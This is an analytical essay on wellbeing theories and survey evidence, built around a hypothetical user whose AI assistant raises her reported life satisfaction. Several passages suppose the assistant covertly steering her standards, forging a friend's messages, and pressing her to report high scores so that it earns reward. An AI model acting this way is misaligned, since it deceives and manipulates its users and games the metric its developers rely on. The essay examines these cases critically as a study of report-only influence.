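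Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, confirmed that people rated their lives lower when Gallup had randomly assigned them to answer political questions first. A question about the direction of the United States lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction. The political questions also affected some groups more than others, and made older people look better off relative to younger ones than they otherwise would have.

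### The same effects in larger samples

The weather effect was very large. Simonsohn points out that the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse is about 1.5 points on the same scale, so rain would have to matter more than widowhood. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, makes the same criticism of mood experiments in general. These experiments averaged 11 people per condition and typically found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. If a sad memory lowers life satisfaction by lowering mood, it should affect mood more than satisfaction, but in these experiments it seemed to affect satisfaction at least as much.

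Yap and colleagues repeated the mood experiments nine times, with five to ten times as many people as the originals. Most of the nine showed no significant effect, and the average effect was about 0.15 of a standard deviation, less than a tenth of the original size. If answers on a 0-to-10 question have a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.3 points. Moving Ana from 5 to 8 would take an effect ten times as large. An average of 0.3 can include a few people whose answers moved that far, but a company that cheers up its users is unlikely to raise most of their answers by 3 points.

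The evidence on weather is similar. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, compared the same Australians' answers in different years with the weather at the time of each interview. They found statistically significant effects that they called "puny" beside those of 1983. Even the best weather in their data would raise answers by only 0.32 of a point compared with the worst. Their summary says that ordinary changes in the weather matter about as much as acquiring a mild disability, which lowered answers by only 0.06. Simonsohn calls the effect in the same Australian data basically zero. Lucas and Lawless found no systematic effect among almost a million Americans, and Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days in a very large Chinese data set. These findings all fit an effect too small to matter for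 most purposes.

The replications are stronger evidence against the 1983 study than against the theory behind it. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that the obvious weather variables barely change people's moods. If rain doesn't make people gloomy, gloom could strongly affect life satisfaction even though rain doesn't. Schwarz similarly pointed out to Simonsohn that the replications did not measure mood.

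Lucas describes a study by Eid and Diener (2004) that assessed mood and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months. Mood went up and down a good deal, but life satisfaction did not, and the changes in life satisfaction were only weakly related to mood. Similarly, Deaton's data show that Americans report more enjoyment and less stress at weekends, yet their average position on the ladder is practically the same every day. Deaton suspects that the ladder is less sensitive to feelings than a question containing the word "satisfied", so this result may not carry over fully to Ana's survey. However, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, a Croatian study that prompted people at intervals to record how they were, concluded that people do mostly use their current feelings when they judge their satisfaction. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation between the two kinds of answer could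 have other causes, such as people answering similar questions in similar ways.

Order effects shrink in the same way. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) failed to reproduce the large differences, and their meta-analysis found that most studies showed only small ones. In Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, Schimmack restates the case, going through the 1999 chapter almost line by line. He says that the dating and marriage experiments are the only two with such strong effects and that Strack worked on both, and he accuses the chapter of citing selectively. His tone is harsh, but he seems right that someone whose marriage matters to her will think of it without a reminder, and that someone reminded of the local bus service will not think it important enough to change her answer. Schwarz and Strack themselves accept that people will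 think of facts as pressing as a divorce without being reminded.

Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect of political questions with 4,500 people recruited online and again with a nationally representative sample of 906. It is less clear how easily a survey designer can remove the effect. The *World Happiness Report 2013* (2013) credits Gallup's extra question with removing over 80% of it, and Lucas thinks the question removed all of it, but when Stone and colleagues tried three remedies, only one helped. Politics may be unusual in that people feel strongly about it but don't normally consider it when they think about their own lives. An assistant could find other subjects like that. If Ana's assistant had spent the ten minutes before the survey on the state of the world, her answer might well have been lower, and avoiding the news would be an easy way to keep scores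 up.

### Stable answers without stored ones

If people made up their evaluations from passing thoughts, the same person should give quite different answers on different occasions. Schwarz and Strack say that they do, putting the correlation between two answers to the same question at around 0.40, and at no more than 0.60 even within a one-hour interview. Lucas, Freedman and Cornman also found a correlation of only 0.62 over an hour. But their interviewees had answered the question in earlier years too, and the answers from the start and the end of the hour correlated equally well with those earlier answers, at between 0.40 and 0.50. An hour of other questions had evidently not moved people away from their usual view. The inconsistency looks more like imprecision in expressing an opinion as one number.

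Studies that follow people for many years can separate this imprecision from real change. Lucas reports estimates of reliability, the share of the variation in answers that is not random error, of about 0.67 in one analysis and 0.75 in another. Questionnaires with several items do better. Schimmack reports that scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale taken a month apart correlate above 0.8. Ratings by friends and relatives also correlate with people's own, at 0.42 on average. Friends and relatives don't know what someone was thinking just before answering, so the agreement has to come from something more lasting.

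These figures are respectable for a survey of thousands but poor for judging one user. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 and reliability is 0.7. Random error then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 on each answer and about 1.5 on the difference between two answers. If errors follow a normal distribution, random error alone will raise about one person in forty by 3 points or more between March and June. A company with a million users would have about 25,000 users like Ana even if its assistant had no effect.

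This stability does not by itself refute the second premise. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 on Monday and again on Friday will get 391 both times without having remembered it. Ana might likewise work out a new evaluation whenever anyone asks and arrive at 5 each time, because she starts from the same job and the same lost friend. The reliability studies are evidence against the idea that people's judgements depend mainly on chance circumstances when they are asked, but they don't show whether people make those judgements in advance.

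Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, describe three ways someone might answer a life-satisfaction question. She might assess each area of her life and add them up, which they think is more work than most people do. She might use whatever comes to mind. Or she might recall a view she already holds, as an experienced coffee drinker can say she likes coffee "a lot" without thinking, while a novice has to consider it. Robinson and Klein conclude that some combination of the three is probably needed. Consistent with this, Feddersen and colleagues found that the small effect of weather on reported life satisfaction faded as people took part in more rounds of the survey, and was almost absent from simpler questions, such as those about their job or health.

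Ana has talked to her assistant about her life for three months, so she is closer to the experienced coffee drinker than most survey respondents are, and she probably has a settled evaluation by June. If so, the second premise is false in her case. That is not entirely reassuring, because she reached her settled view in conversation with the assistant. If the assistant had taught her to expect less, she would now remember that her life is an 8 and give the same answer whatever her mood or the order of the questions.

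### Feldman's dilemma

Fred Feldman argues that people who have never asked themselves how their lives are going are also a problem for whole-life satisfaction theories, on which a person is happy when she judges that her life as a whole measures up to her ideals. His objection applies equally to the life-satisfaction theory of wellbeing. A midwife might go from work to choir practice to bed, enjoy nearly all of it, and not have taken stock of her life in years. If only the judgements people actually make count, she has made none, so she does not count as doing well. If the judgement she would make counts, the theorist has to specify the circumstances in which she would make it, because it might depend on her mood or on whether she had just been talking about politics.

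The more her answer would vary, the more serious the second half of the dilemma is. If the effects were as large as those in the dating experiment, we could not say what she thinks of her life. With effects of a few tenths of a point, her judgement is only a little vague, which a theorist can accept. Nearly everybody believes that no giraffe has ever been prime minister, although hardly anybody has considered the matter, and we can say so without specifying how they would be asked. The midwife's satisfaction is less clear-cut, but if she would say 7 or 8 under almost any ordinary questioning, it seems fair to call her satisfied.

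Even if the midwife's answers would never vary, asking her to assess her life would interrupt the absorption that made it go so well, and might depress her. A theory that defines her happiness by her answer would therefore commit what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which is defining something by what would happen in circumstances that would themselves alter it. Suikkanen (2011), in *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, tries to avoid this by proposing that a person is happy if a better-informed and more rational version of her would judge that her actual life matches the best life-plan for her. Suikkanen later explained that this idealised version is a theoretical construct that draws up the plan from the real person's cares and concerns, so nobody has to interrupt the midwife. Feldman replied with a new dilemma about which actions the idealised version may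 include in the plan, and Suikkanen defended the proposal in *The advice models of happiness*.

Suikkanen's proposal widens the gap between the report and what it is supposed to measure, so it does not help someone who hopes to rule out report-only influence. If what matters is the verdict of an idealised Ana, the real Ana's answer and her sincere private judgement can both be wrong about it. An hour of good cheer would raise her score without changing what she cares about or whether her life fits it, so the idealised verdict would stay the same.

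### What the assistant leaves unchanged

Even if people never had an evaluation before being asked for one, the argument's conclusion would not follow. In Schwarz and Strack's own model, people edit a judgement they have already made. In one version of June, the assistant has told Ana that low scores count against it, and in a second version it has not. In both, she thinks about her job and her friend for a few seconds and decides that 5 is about right, but she writes 8 in the first and 5 in the second. Her evaluation is the same in both versions, even though it did not exist in May. The argument works only if "stays fixed" means "lasts a long time", but neither answer editing nor rescaling requires that, since both happen after the judgement.

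Some people may skip the judgement altogether. Suppose Ana is late for a train, remembers that the assistant wants a good score, and presses 8 without thinking about her life. She has no evaluation for the assistant's influence to leave unchanged. But the assistant has still obtained a higher number without changing anything else about her, which is a clear case of report-only influence. The first premise is therefore too strong. A report-only influence has to leave the person's wellbeing as it was, and an evaluation matters only if evaluations are part of wellbeing or a guide to it. Hedonists, for example, would look at how pleasant her days are, which doesn't depend on whether anyone surveys her.

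The mood lift is harder to classify because the assistant intervenes while Ana is forming her judgement. If she already had a settled view of her life, she lost sight of it for one good hour, and her answer of 8 misrepresents what she thinks. If she had no settled view, 8 is her first opinion on the question. An observer may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Many people are probably somewhere in between, with a rough idea of how their lives are going that mood can shift a little.

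Schwarz and Clore's experiment suggests a way to tell these cases apart, although its main result has not held up well. When the telephone interviewer mentioned the weather, people stopped letting it affect their answers, as if agreeing that rain was no reason to think less of their lives. We could similarly remind Ana that she has just spent an hour being cheered up, then ask her again. If she says "oh, then more like a 5", the good mood was distorting her judgement by her own standards. If the assistant had instead helped her make up with her friend, reminding her of that would give her no reason to change her answer.

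## Life-satisfaction theories: when wellbeing is the evaluation

Suppose Ana's answer exactly matches her evaluation of her life. Life-satisfaction theorists think that evaluation settles how well off she is. She can be wrong about her friend, her salary or the weather, but on the simplest version of the theory she can't be wrong about how well her life is going for her.

### The verdict on the five cases

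Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A theory of wellbeing has to list the things that are good for us, and it also has to explain what makes them good. Life-satisfaction theorists list one thing, the evaluation. Their explanation is *subjectivism*, the view that each person is the authority on what makes her own life go well. (Plant argues that this makes the theory a desire theory in disguise, which its defenders deny.)

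A life-satisfaction theorist has to value satisfaction as a judgment about your life, rather than for how it feels. If satisfaction were good for you because it feels good, it would be good for the same reason as a hot bath or any other pleasant experience, and the theory would be hedonism. The philosopher Dan Haybron, whom Plant quotes at length, gives examples in which the judgment and the feeling differ. Gloomy philosophers can be satisfied with their lives because they think their work is worthwhile, and people in a small town can lead pleasant lives but be dissatisfied because they long for the city. The life-satisfaction theory implies that the gloomy philosophers are better off than the people in the small town.

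The verdict on Ana follows in a few steps.

1. Ana's wellbeing consists in her evaluation of her life, and the more favourable the evaluation, the better off she is.
2. A report-only influence changes her report and leaves her wellbeing as it was.
3. So an influence is report-only exactly when it changes her report and leaves her evaluation as it was.
4. Answer editing and rescaling leave her evaluation as it was. Changed standards, the mood lift and the changed life all raise it.
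5. So only answer editing and rescaling are report-only.

Step 2 is a definition and step 4 follows from how the cases are set up, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1. Whether the mood lift changed Ana's wellbeing depends on which evaluation the theorist counts. If it is whatever she thinks at the time, she really was better off until supper. If it is only her settled view, and she has one, the good hour didn't change it, so the mood lift is report-only too.

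A company that accepted this theory could treat any lasting rise in reported life satisfaction as an improvement in people's lives, provided they answered honestly and read the scale the same way each time. But helping Ana with the letter and teaching her to expect less would be equally good for her if both took her from 5 to 8, and teaching her to expect less is easier because it doesn't require the friend to write back. The friendship would add to her wellbeing only through her opinion of her life, so if the two of them made up and she still thought her life was a 5, she would be no better off.

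Life-satisfaction theories are attractive in some cases where a person's standards change. Consider a man who lost the use of his legs, came to care about wheelchair basketball, and says that his life is going well again. A life-satisfaction theorist can believe him, whereas someone with a fixed list of what a good life contains may have to tell him that he is mistaken.

### The whimsicality objection

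Plant's main objection is that the theory makes wellbeing far too easy to change. In his case "Philosopher, King", you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy. You have, so you concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England. You aren't, so you conclude that your life could not be going worse. The theory implies that you were right both times, so your wellbeing fell from the maximum to the minimum overnight, even though only your opinion of your life changed.

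Plant adds that if this is possible then wellbeing is trivial, because anybody could have as much of it as they liked by changing their mind. Other theories don't have this problem, because wishing for happiness, love or knowledge doesn't supply them. Some desire theorists hold that your good is whatever you would want if you knew all the facts and had time to think. This view also avoids the problem, since such desires should be stable, but its defenders may have to accept that counting blades of grass is a good life for someone who, after full reflection, wants to spend his life that way.

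One reply is that people are not in fact whimsical. Plant answers that a theory of wellbeing has to be right about possible cases as well as common ones. Hedonists, for example, still have to discuss the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that feeds its user a pleasant simulated life, even though nobody has built one. Plant seems right about the theory, but the reply is a better defence of life-satisfaction surveys, since people's answers are moderately stable over years and rarely swing from 10 to 0. However, the people in those studies mostly had nobody trying to change their minds. Ana would not give up a long-held ambition overnight, but she might after three months of daily conversation with an assistant that pushed her to. The reply is therefore least reassuring for users of a persuasive assistant.

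Plant also argues that people ought to be whimsical even if they aren't. Even someone who doubts the theory should decide that their life is perfect, because doing so takes little effort and, if the theory is true, will make their life perfect. The argument has the form of Pascal's wager and shares a weakness with it. People can't believe something just by deciding to, so becoming convinced that their life could not be better takes more than a small effort.

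A subjectivist can also restrict how people evaluate their lives without restricting what they conclude. For instance, an evaluation might not count if it rests on a contradiction. Plant accepts that this is coherent, because someone can be the authority on her own life without being the authority on logic. But he thinks such procedural limits don't rule out whims, since a person who reasons impeccably can still decide that her life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. Haybron protests that even the most ardent subjectivist will see something wrong with a woman who approves of her life because three is a prime number. Plant replies that a subjectivist who says so is judging which grounds are good, so the woman is no longer the authority on her own life. Plant seems right that procedural limits don't rule out whims people come up with by themselves. They may do much more against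 whims induced by somebody else, which are the ones that matter for Ana.

The best reply is to add a sincerity condition, which requires you to believe that something matters to you, not just say so. This answers the objection that anyone could have maximum wellbeing just by declaring it, but not the case of a person who sincerely cares only about whether Paris is the capital of France. Plant thinks it hardly more plausible that her life is going well. Plant may be right, but she is very hard to imagine. If she has no friends and a bad back, she must be truly unbothered by both, and it is not clear how much weight we should give to our intuitions about somebody so strange.

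Plant's other argument against requiring sincerity concerns a gay man from a deeply religious family who believes that homosexuality is immoral. He would like to stop believing it but can't. Plant thinks the man should be able to conclude that his life is going well, but if only sincere beliefs count, it is going badly. If beliefs he can't control determine his wellbeing, it is hard to see how he is the authority on it, but if they don't, nothing stops him from choosing his wellbeing at whim.

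The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because being an authority on something doesn't require control over it. You are the authority on whether a joke amuses you, but you can't decide to be amused. It also isn't obvious that the theory is wrong about this man. Someone who thinks his way of living is a sin may well be doing badly, and a friend who talked him out of that belief would do him a great deal of good by changing his standards, while leaving everything else in his life the same.

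Finally, Plant adapts a question from Plato. Is my life going well because I judge it to be, or do I judge it to be going well because it is? He compares wellbeing to height: I should think I'm tall because I am tall, and thinking so doesn't make me taller. A life-satisfaction theorist will say that wellbeing is more like being amused. Since this is what the two sides disagree about, the comparison with height does little to settle the argument.

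The objection doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that the theory has an awkward feature. On the unrestricted version, the source of a new standard makes no difference to your wellbeing. If deciding that only the throne matters would make you worse off, you would be just as much worse off if an acquaintance had talked you into it on a whim, and you would return to maximum wellbeing as soon as he talked you out of it.

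### Is a satisfactory life a good one?

Haybron raises a different worry, about the word "satisfied". In his view, life satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough, and people who think their own life is going badly can still be satisfied with it, because it could be worse and they see no reason to complain.

Plant considers three things this worry might mean. The first is that people don't know where "good enough" begins. Plant replies that it is up to them to draw the line, which is the whole appeal of the theory. The second is that people treat the question as pass or fail. But 96 to 99% of those asked will answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and their answers predict what they do. For instance, the more dissatisfied people are with a job, the more likely they are to leave it. The third is that someone might be satisfied with a life that she judges to be going badly. Plant says this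 is inconsistent on the theory, because she would be judging her life to be going well and badly at once.

The high response rate shows only that people will pick a number when asked. The finding about jobs is better evidence that the number means something. Plant's last answer is the least convincing. A traveller can be satisfied with a hotel room she would call mediocre without contradicting herself, because finding a room acceptable is different from judging it good. A theorist who accepts this can hold that wellbeing consists in how well a person thinks her life is going, rather than in how satisfied she is with it. Plant himself points to a question that fits this version better, Gallup's ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

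This choice makes the report-only class slightly larger. Suppose the assistant has taught Ana to put up with things. She thinks her life is going no better than in March, but she has stopped minding. The ONS question is about satisfaction, so she answers 8, honestly and with the same reading of the scale as before. She would still put herself at 5 on the ladder. If wellbeing is how well she thinks her life is going, the assistant has raised only her report. Some of the transplant patients who called their lives good, considering what they had been through, may have been in a similar position. Asking both questions would help identify such cases.

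Haybron also doubts that people have a settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, which would make their overall judgement largely arbitrary even from their own point of view. Plant regards this as a strength of the theory, because people may add things up however they like. But it would also make the judgement easier for an assistant to shift. If Ana has no fixed view of how much the lost friend counts against the decent job, a few weeks of talking mostly about the job could take her from 5 to 8 without her giving up anything she cares about.

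### Sumner's authenticity condition

In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (1996), the philosopher Wayne Sumner defends a version of the theory in which the origin of an evaluation does matter. He holds that wellbeing consists in *authentic* happiness. Happiness in this sense is close to life satisfaction. It involves judging that your life, on balance, meets your standards or expectations, and also feeling fulfilled by it. It is authentic only if the evaluation is informed and autonomous.

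The two requirements guard against different kinds of interference. To evaluate her life, Ana needs beliefs about what it is like and standards to compare it with, and someone can tamper with either.

The information requirement concerns beliefs. Sumner's example is a person who is content with her life because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful. She would be deeply dissatisfied if she found out, and Sumner denies that her life is going well for her. To meet the requirement, she doesn't have to know everything about her partner, only what would change her evaluation of the parts of her life that matter to her. As Petersen (2008) explains it in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, a person is well enough informed when no new information would lead her to evaluate her life differently.

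Sumner's autonomy requirement concerns the standards by which people judge their lives, and he developed it with an argument by the economist Amartya Sen in mind. Sen described people such as a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not otherwise bear their lives. He thought it a serious ethical mistake to conclude from their contentment that they had lost little. Sumner argues that indoctrination or exploitation has artificially lowered their standards. In his view, they may be fully informed but have lacked the chance to form their own values. So their satisfaction doesn't count as wellbeing unless it is autonomous, which rules out evaluations produced by manipulation.

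This condition changes step 1 of the argument about Ana, because her wellbeing now consists in her authentic evaluation of her life. If the assistant manipulated her into expecting less, her 8 doesn't count, even though she believes it, would repeat it to a stranger, and reads the scale as she always has. A manipulation that changes her standards can therefore be report-only. The information requirement makes still more manipulations report-only. Suppose the friend never replied and the assistant forged his messages. Ana thinks they are reconciled and judges her life accordingly. On the unrestricted theory, she is as well off as if he had written the messages. On Sumner's theory she isn't, because learning the truth would change her evaluation.

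### What is left when an evaluation doesn't count

Even if Ana's new evaluation doesn't count, we can't conclude that the assistant changed only her report until we know how well off she is in June, setting aside her 8. Sumner's condition doesn't obviously tell us. There are three main possible answers.

The simplest option is her earlier evaluation. Ana judged her life a 5 the last time she did so without interference, so it still counts as a 5. But an earlier evaluation can go out of date. Suppose she lost her job in May and would have judged her life a 3 by June without the manipulation, though the assistant has kept her at 8.

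| Ana's wellbeing in June consists in | Nothing else has changed | She lost her job in May |
|---|---|---|
| her earlier evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| the evaluation she would have reached without manipulation | 5 | 3 |
| no evaluation | no level | no level |

The first row can't be right, because it implies that the assistant protected Ana's wellbeing from the loss of her job by manipulating her. Without the manipulation, she would now be at 3. The first row also doesn't help with people like Sen's housewife, who may never have had an earlier evaluation free of interference.

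The second candidate, the evaluation Ana would have reached if nobody had manipulated her, avoids both problems. Plant's general objection to hypothetical judgements, that you are no longer the authority on your wellbeing if it depends on what some imaginary person would think, might apply here. But this imaginary person is only Ana with one influence removed, who is very different from the perfectly informed and rational advisers Plant has in mind. And anyone who asks whether an influence changed her wellbeing already has to ask how things would have gone without it.

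It is harder to decide what would have happened without the manipulation. The assistant might have avoided the subject, and Ana would still consider her life a 5. Or it might have made the same case openly and convinced her that her life was an 8. The most sensible rule seems to be to remove only what was hidden or unfair and keep the topics and facts the same. But people could apply this rule carefully and still disagree by a point or two.

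The third candidate is that Ana has no wellbeing in June. Taken literally, Sumner's requirements imply this, since he treats them as necessary for someone like her to have any. The influence would then have removed whatever wellbeing she had, not just changed her report. That seems much too strong if she is cheerful, healthy and mistaken only about why she stopped wanting a job.

Petersen shows how odd this is with a case about fear. A man holds a toy gun to your head, counts to ten and walks away. You think the gun is real, and you have never felt worse in your life. Petersen argues that Sumner can't say you were badly off during those ten seconds, because you lacked a fact that would have changed how you felt. Sumner has a fairly good answer, because he lets people reassess a period of their lives once they know the truth, and nearly anyone would look back on those seconds as dreadful.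 But Petersen can reply that someone who never learns the gun was a toy was surely badly off too.

His other case is a hospital visit. You have time to see only one of two dying acquaintances. A visit would make the first very happy because he would wrongly believe that you like him, but if he knew the truth he would say that it had done nothing for him. The second already knows that you would be visiting for the sake of your conscience, and would enjoy it a little. If only authentic happiness adds to wellbeing, and only wellbeing matters morally, as Sumner also believes, then other things being equal you should visit the second man. Petersen finds that hard to accept. He considers giving inauthentic happiness partial credit, an idea that Sumner also mentions, but the requirements would then no longer be necessary conditions for wellbeing. If the credit were one third, Ana's manipulated 3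 points would count as 1, and she would be at 6. A company that trained its assistant on that basis would still reward it for manipulating her, though less.

If none of Ana's evaluations count, she is also in the same position as creatures that can't evaluate their lives at all. Plant objects that on a life-satisfaction theory nothing can be good or bad for a dog, not even being set on fire, because a dog has no view of its life as a whole. Sumner responds that for such creatures it is enough to find life agreeable or disagreeable. One could extend this to Ana and say that if her evaluation doesn't count, how her days feel determines how well off she is. But Sumner meant his response for creatures that lack the capacity to evaluate their lives, and Ana has that capacity. Plant would add that the extension makes pleasure matter for people whether or not they think it does, which a subjectivist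 can't accept.

Of the three, the evaluation Ana would have reached without manipulation fits best. It implies, as expected, that her wellbeing is unchanged at 5, and it explains why.

### Open and covert influence

Everything now depends on whether the assistant manipulated Ana, so it helps to compare two ways in which it could have changed her standards.

In the open version, the assistant tells Ana in April that she still seems to measure her life against a job she once hoped for, and asks whether she wants it any more. It sets out the case for trying again and the case for letting go. She argues with it, talks to her sister, and over several weeks decides she doesn't want the job. In June she can explain how she changed her mind, and she is glad she did.

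In the covert version, the assistant never raises the matter. Whenever she mentions the job, it changes the subject or brings up somebody who got what he wanted and regretted it. It replies warmly when she sounds content and flatly when she sounds ambitious. After three months, she no longer hopes for the job and thinks she has grown out of wanting it.

Ana's evaluation in June may be word for word the same in both versions. On the unrestricted theory she has gained 3 points either way, but with the authenticity condition she has gained them only in the open version. Many people will agree with the second verdict, and since nothing about Ana in June distinguishes the two cases, that verdict must depend on how she came to her evaluation. This is probably the best argument for Sumner's condition.

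But the condition needs some test of autonomy, and Sumner never settles on one. According to Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008), Sumner finds John Christman's test the most promising. Christman looks at how a person came to hold a value. The value isn't authentically hers if she would have resisted acquiring it had she been paying attention to the process and able to reflect on it. In the open version, Ana was paying attention and didn't resist, so her new standard passes. In the covert version, it fails if she would have resisted had she been shown in April what the assistant was doing.

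Learning where a value came from can change people's minds about it. Hawkins's example is Shakuntala, a character in Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, who lives in a home for Hindu widows in the 1930s. A young man tells her that the rules confining widows exist to save families the expense of keeping them. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she asks him to help a child widow escape.

Hawkins doubts that everyone would react like this. In what she calls the *horizon problem*, some people are badly placed to see how limited their lives are, so their own judgement is a poor guide to their good. One of her cases develops Sen's example of the dominated housewife. Loving parents send their daughter to a school that teaches female subservience every day and severely punishes girls who think for themselves, and they forbid her to speak to neighbours who live differently. She grows up to be an exhausted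 and often lonely wife who doesn't get enough to eat, because the men and boys eat first. Full information about other women's lives need not change her mind, since such lives don't fit her idea of a woman's proper role.

Christman's test doesn't help either. The woman trusted her parents and teachers as a girl. Even if she had thought about her schooling, she would have seen no reason to resist it, because suspicion of one-sided teaching is itself a value that nobody had taught her. Her values therefore pass the test, and if she is satisfied with her life, Sumner has to accept her verdict.

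Ana, too, might trust the assistant enough to say, on seeing what it was doing, that it only wanted to cheer her up. She wouldn't have resisted, so under Christman's test the covertly acquired standard would count as hers and her wellbeing really would have risen to 8. The more a user trusts an assistant, the less the test protects her from it. That is a serious weakness, given that participants in the donation experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues found chatbots more trustworthy than human advisers.

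Asking Ana afterwards isn't much better, because she would judge the process by the standards it gave her. Once she no longer wants the job, she can easily be grateful to whatever stopped her wanting it. In later work Christman asks whether a person feels alienated from a value given its history, and he allows that she may have acquired a good value by bad means. By that test, Ana could learn that she had been covertly influenced, feel no alienation, and keep her 8. Her later endorsement can't be what makes the open version better, since she might endorse the change in both versions. A more plausible reason is that in April, while she still wanted the job, she knew what the assistant was suggesting and could have said no.

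### Who has the last word

Sumner leaves a lot to the person's later opinion. He says that when we learn the truth and look back on a part of our lives, there is no right answer about how to react, and it is "surely up to us". Petersen applies this to a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving, when his wife is unfaithful and his partner is robbing the company. If he had lived to find out, he might have called it all a farce, and then his life was never good. Or he might have said that they cheated him but his life was great anyway, and then it was a good life.

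Petersen then asks what happens if the person changes their mind again. Suppose Ana learns in September what the assistant did and decides that she wasn't doing well in June after all. Two years later, with different priorities, she thinks June was fine. She is informed and autonomous both times. Sumner doesn't say which verdict has authority. If it is always the latest one, how well off she was in June can keep changing for the rest of her life, and a developer could never give that month a final score.

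Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, distinguishes extreme from moderate subjectivism and argues that Sumner's account of authenticity commits him to the extreme kind. A passage from Sumner that Tupa (2010) quotes in *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* supports this. Sumner considers requiring that people's beliefs about their lives be justified, but rejects the requirement because it would dictate how much it should matter to them that they fall short of an ideal knower. "But that is for them to decide", he writes. Authenticity was meant to limit what counts as a person's verdict on her life, but Sumner lets the person decide how much one of those limits matters.

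Tupa concludes that Sumner's theory is seriously flawed as it stands, and that Sumner's own arguments, followed through, support a slightly but significantly different position. In *Happiness*, a talk that argues for objective standards of wellbeing, Badhwar objects that even plainly inauthentic people can meet Sumner's conditions for authenticity.

Sumner can accept much of this. He wanted a theory on which the person's point of view is authoritative, so it isn't a problem for him that her point of view keeps coming back in. If someone learns that her husband deceived her for ten years and still sincerely says that they were good years, it would be presumptuous to tell her that they weren't. But this defence works better for deception about facts than for interference with standards. The deceived wife judges those years by her own values once she has better information, whereas Ana judges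 by values that the assistant gave her, which more information doesn't remove.

### Low standards that nobody planted

Hawkins's more radical claim is that authentic values can be just as bad a guide to wellbeing as inauthentic ones. She retells the story of Quoyle, the hero of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, who adores a wife who steals from him and openly takes lovers. In Hawkins's version, nobody abused him as a child. He was born more sensitive to rejection than most people, to parents who admired good looks and assertiveness. To avoid their disapproval he adopted their ideals, which he could never meet, and came to think little of himself. This process was not abnormal or deceptive, and it depended on what Quoyle himself was like, so the resulting values are hard to call inauthentic. Correcting his beliefs may not help, since people can know that they are talented and still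 feel worthless.

Something similar could happen to Ana without any manipulation. She might have taken one rejection letter very hard and concluded that people like her don't get jobs like that. The assistant only has to agree with her, kindly, whenever she says so. By June she has settled for what she has and rates her life an 8. Nobody hid anything from her or gave her a standard she didn't already half hold, so Sumner would apparently count the whole rise as a gain in wellbeing. An assistant rewarded for higher scores could earn more reward from users with a low opinion of themselves just by never disputing that opinion.

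The obvious fix is to count an evaluation only if the person has a reasonable level of self-esteem. Hawkins asks what level that would be. We tend to decide that someone's self-esteem is too low because we think her choices are bad for her. That means we have already decided what is good for her, which a subjectivist isn't supposed to do.

A defender of Sumner can reply that if the wife and Quoyle have all the facts and hold their values as their own, the feeling that they are doing badly may only show that we value independence and they don't. Hawkins thinks this reply misses the source of the feeling. We may believe that the wife would appreciate the healthier, pleasanter life if she were living it with the values that go with it, even though she can't see this now. We can believe this without thinking that independence is good for her whether or not she could ever appreciate it. Hawkins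 therefore suggests that subjectivists still require that a person with a good life be able to recognise it as good, but accept that someone can have a bad life without being able to recognise it as bad.

This is a reasonable compromise for the wife, who is hungry, worn out and lonely, and whose values stop her from seeing how bad that is. It gives much less guidance about Ana. She would presumably appreciate the life with the better job if she were living it, but she also appreciates the one she has, and she isn't in acute distress. If she were lying awake in distress most nights and still entering an 8, it would be much easier to believe that the assistant had raised her evaluation without doing anything for her. Some of the unease about lowered standards may therefore come from a suspicion that the person's days feel worse than the report suggests, regardless of who lowered the standards.

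## Hedonism: when wellbeing is how life feels

Hedonists think that wellbeing consists entirely in how pleasant or unpleasant a person's life is, which is roughly how Heathwood states the theory in *Happiness and Well-Being*. If Ana's days feel no better in June than in March, she is no better off, no matter what she thinks of them or how she came to think it.

1. Every episode of pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it, every episode of pain is bad, and nothing else is good or bad in itself for anyone.
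2. An episode's value depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts.
3. The value of a life, or of part of one, is the sum of the values of the pleasures and pains in it.

For hedonists, a person's judgment of her life therefore has no special authority. Heathwood imagines a woman who would dismiss her life as a miserable waste of time, but who enjoys her morning walks, is happy that her motorcycle is running well, and is rarely unhappy. They count her life as happy. Her low opinion of it lowers her wellbeing only if it pains her, and then no more than an equally strong annoyance about the motorcycle would.

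Hedonists also avoid Sumner's problem of deciding which of Ana's changing verdicts on June has authority. For a hedonist, her wellbeing in June depends only on the pleasures and pains she had that month, and nothing she decides in September can change them. This makes it easy to explain how a report can differ from a person's wellbeing, but how often that happens depends on what pleasure is.

### Pleasure as a feeling or an attitude

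A hot shower on a cold day gives most people a pleasant sensation, which philosophers call a sensory pleasure. They call being pleased that the rain has stopped an attitudinal pleasure. It seems different because it is directed at a fact and involves no particular sensation.

On the classical view, all pleasure is a matter of feeling. Locke thought it was a simple sensation that nobody can describe to someone who hasn't had it. C. D. Broad suggested in 1930 that it is a quality other sensations have to different degrees, as sounds are more or less loud. Heathwood doubts both. Solving a crossword clue and biting into a cold plum don't seem to share any one sensation. And if pleasantness worked like loudness, two people who got exactly the same taste from an olive would have to enjoy it equally.

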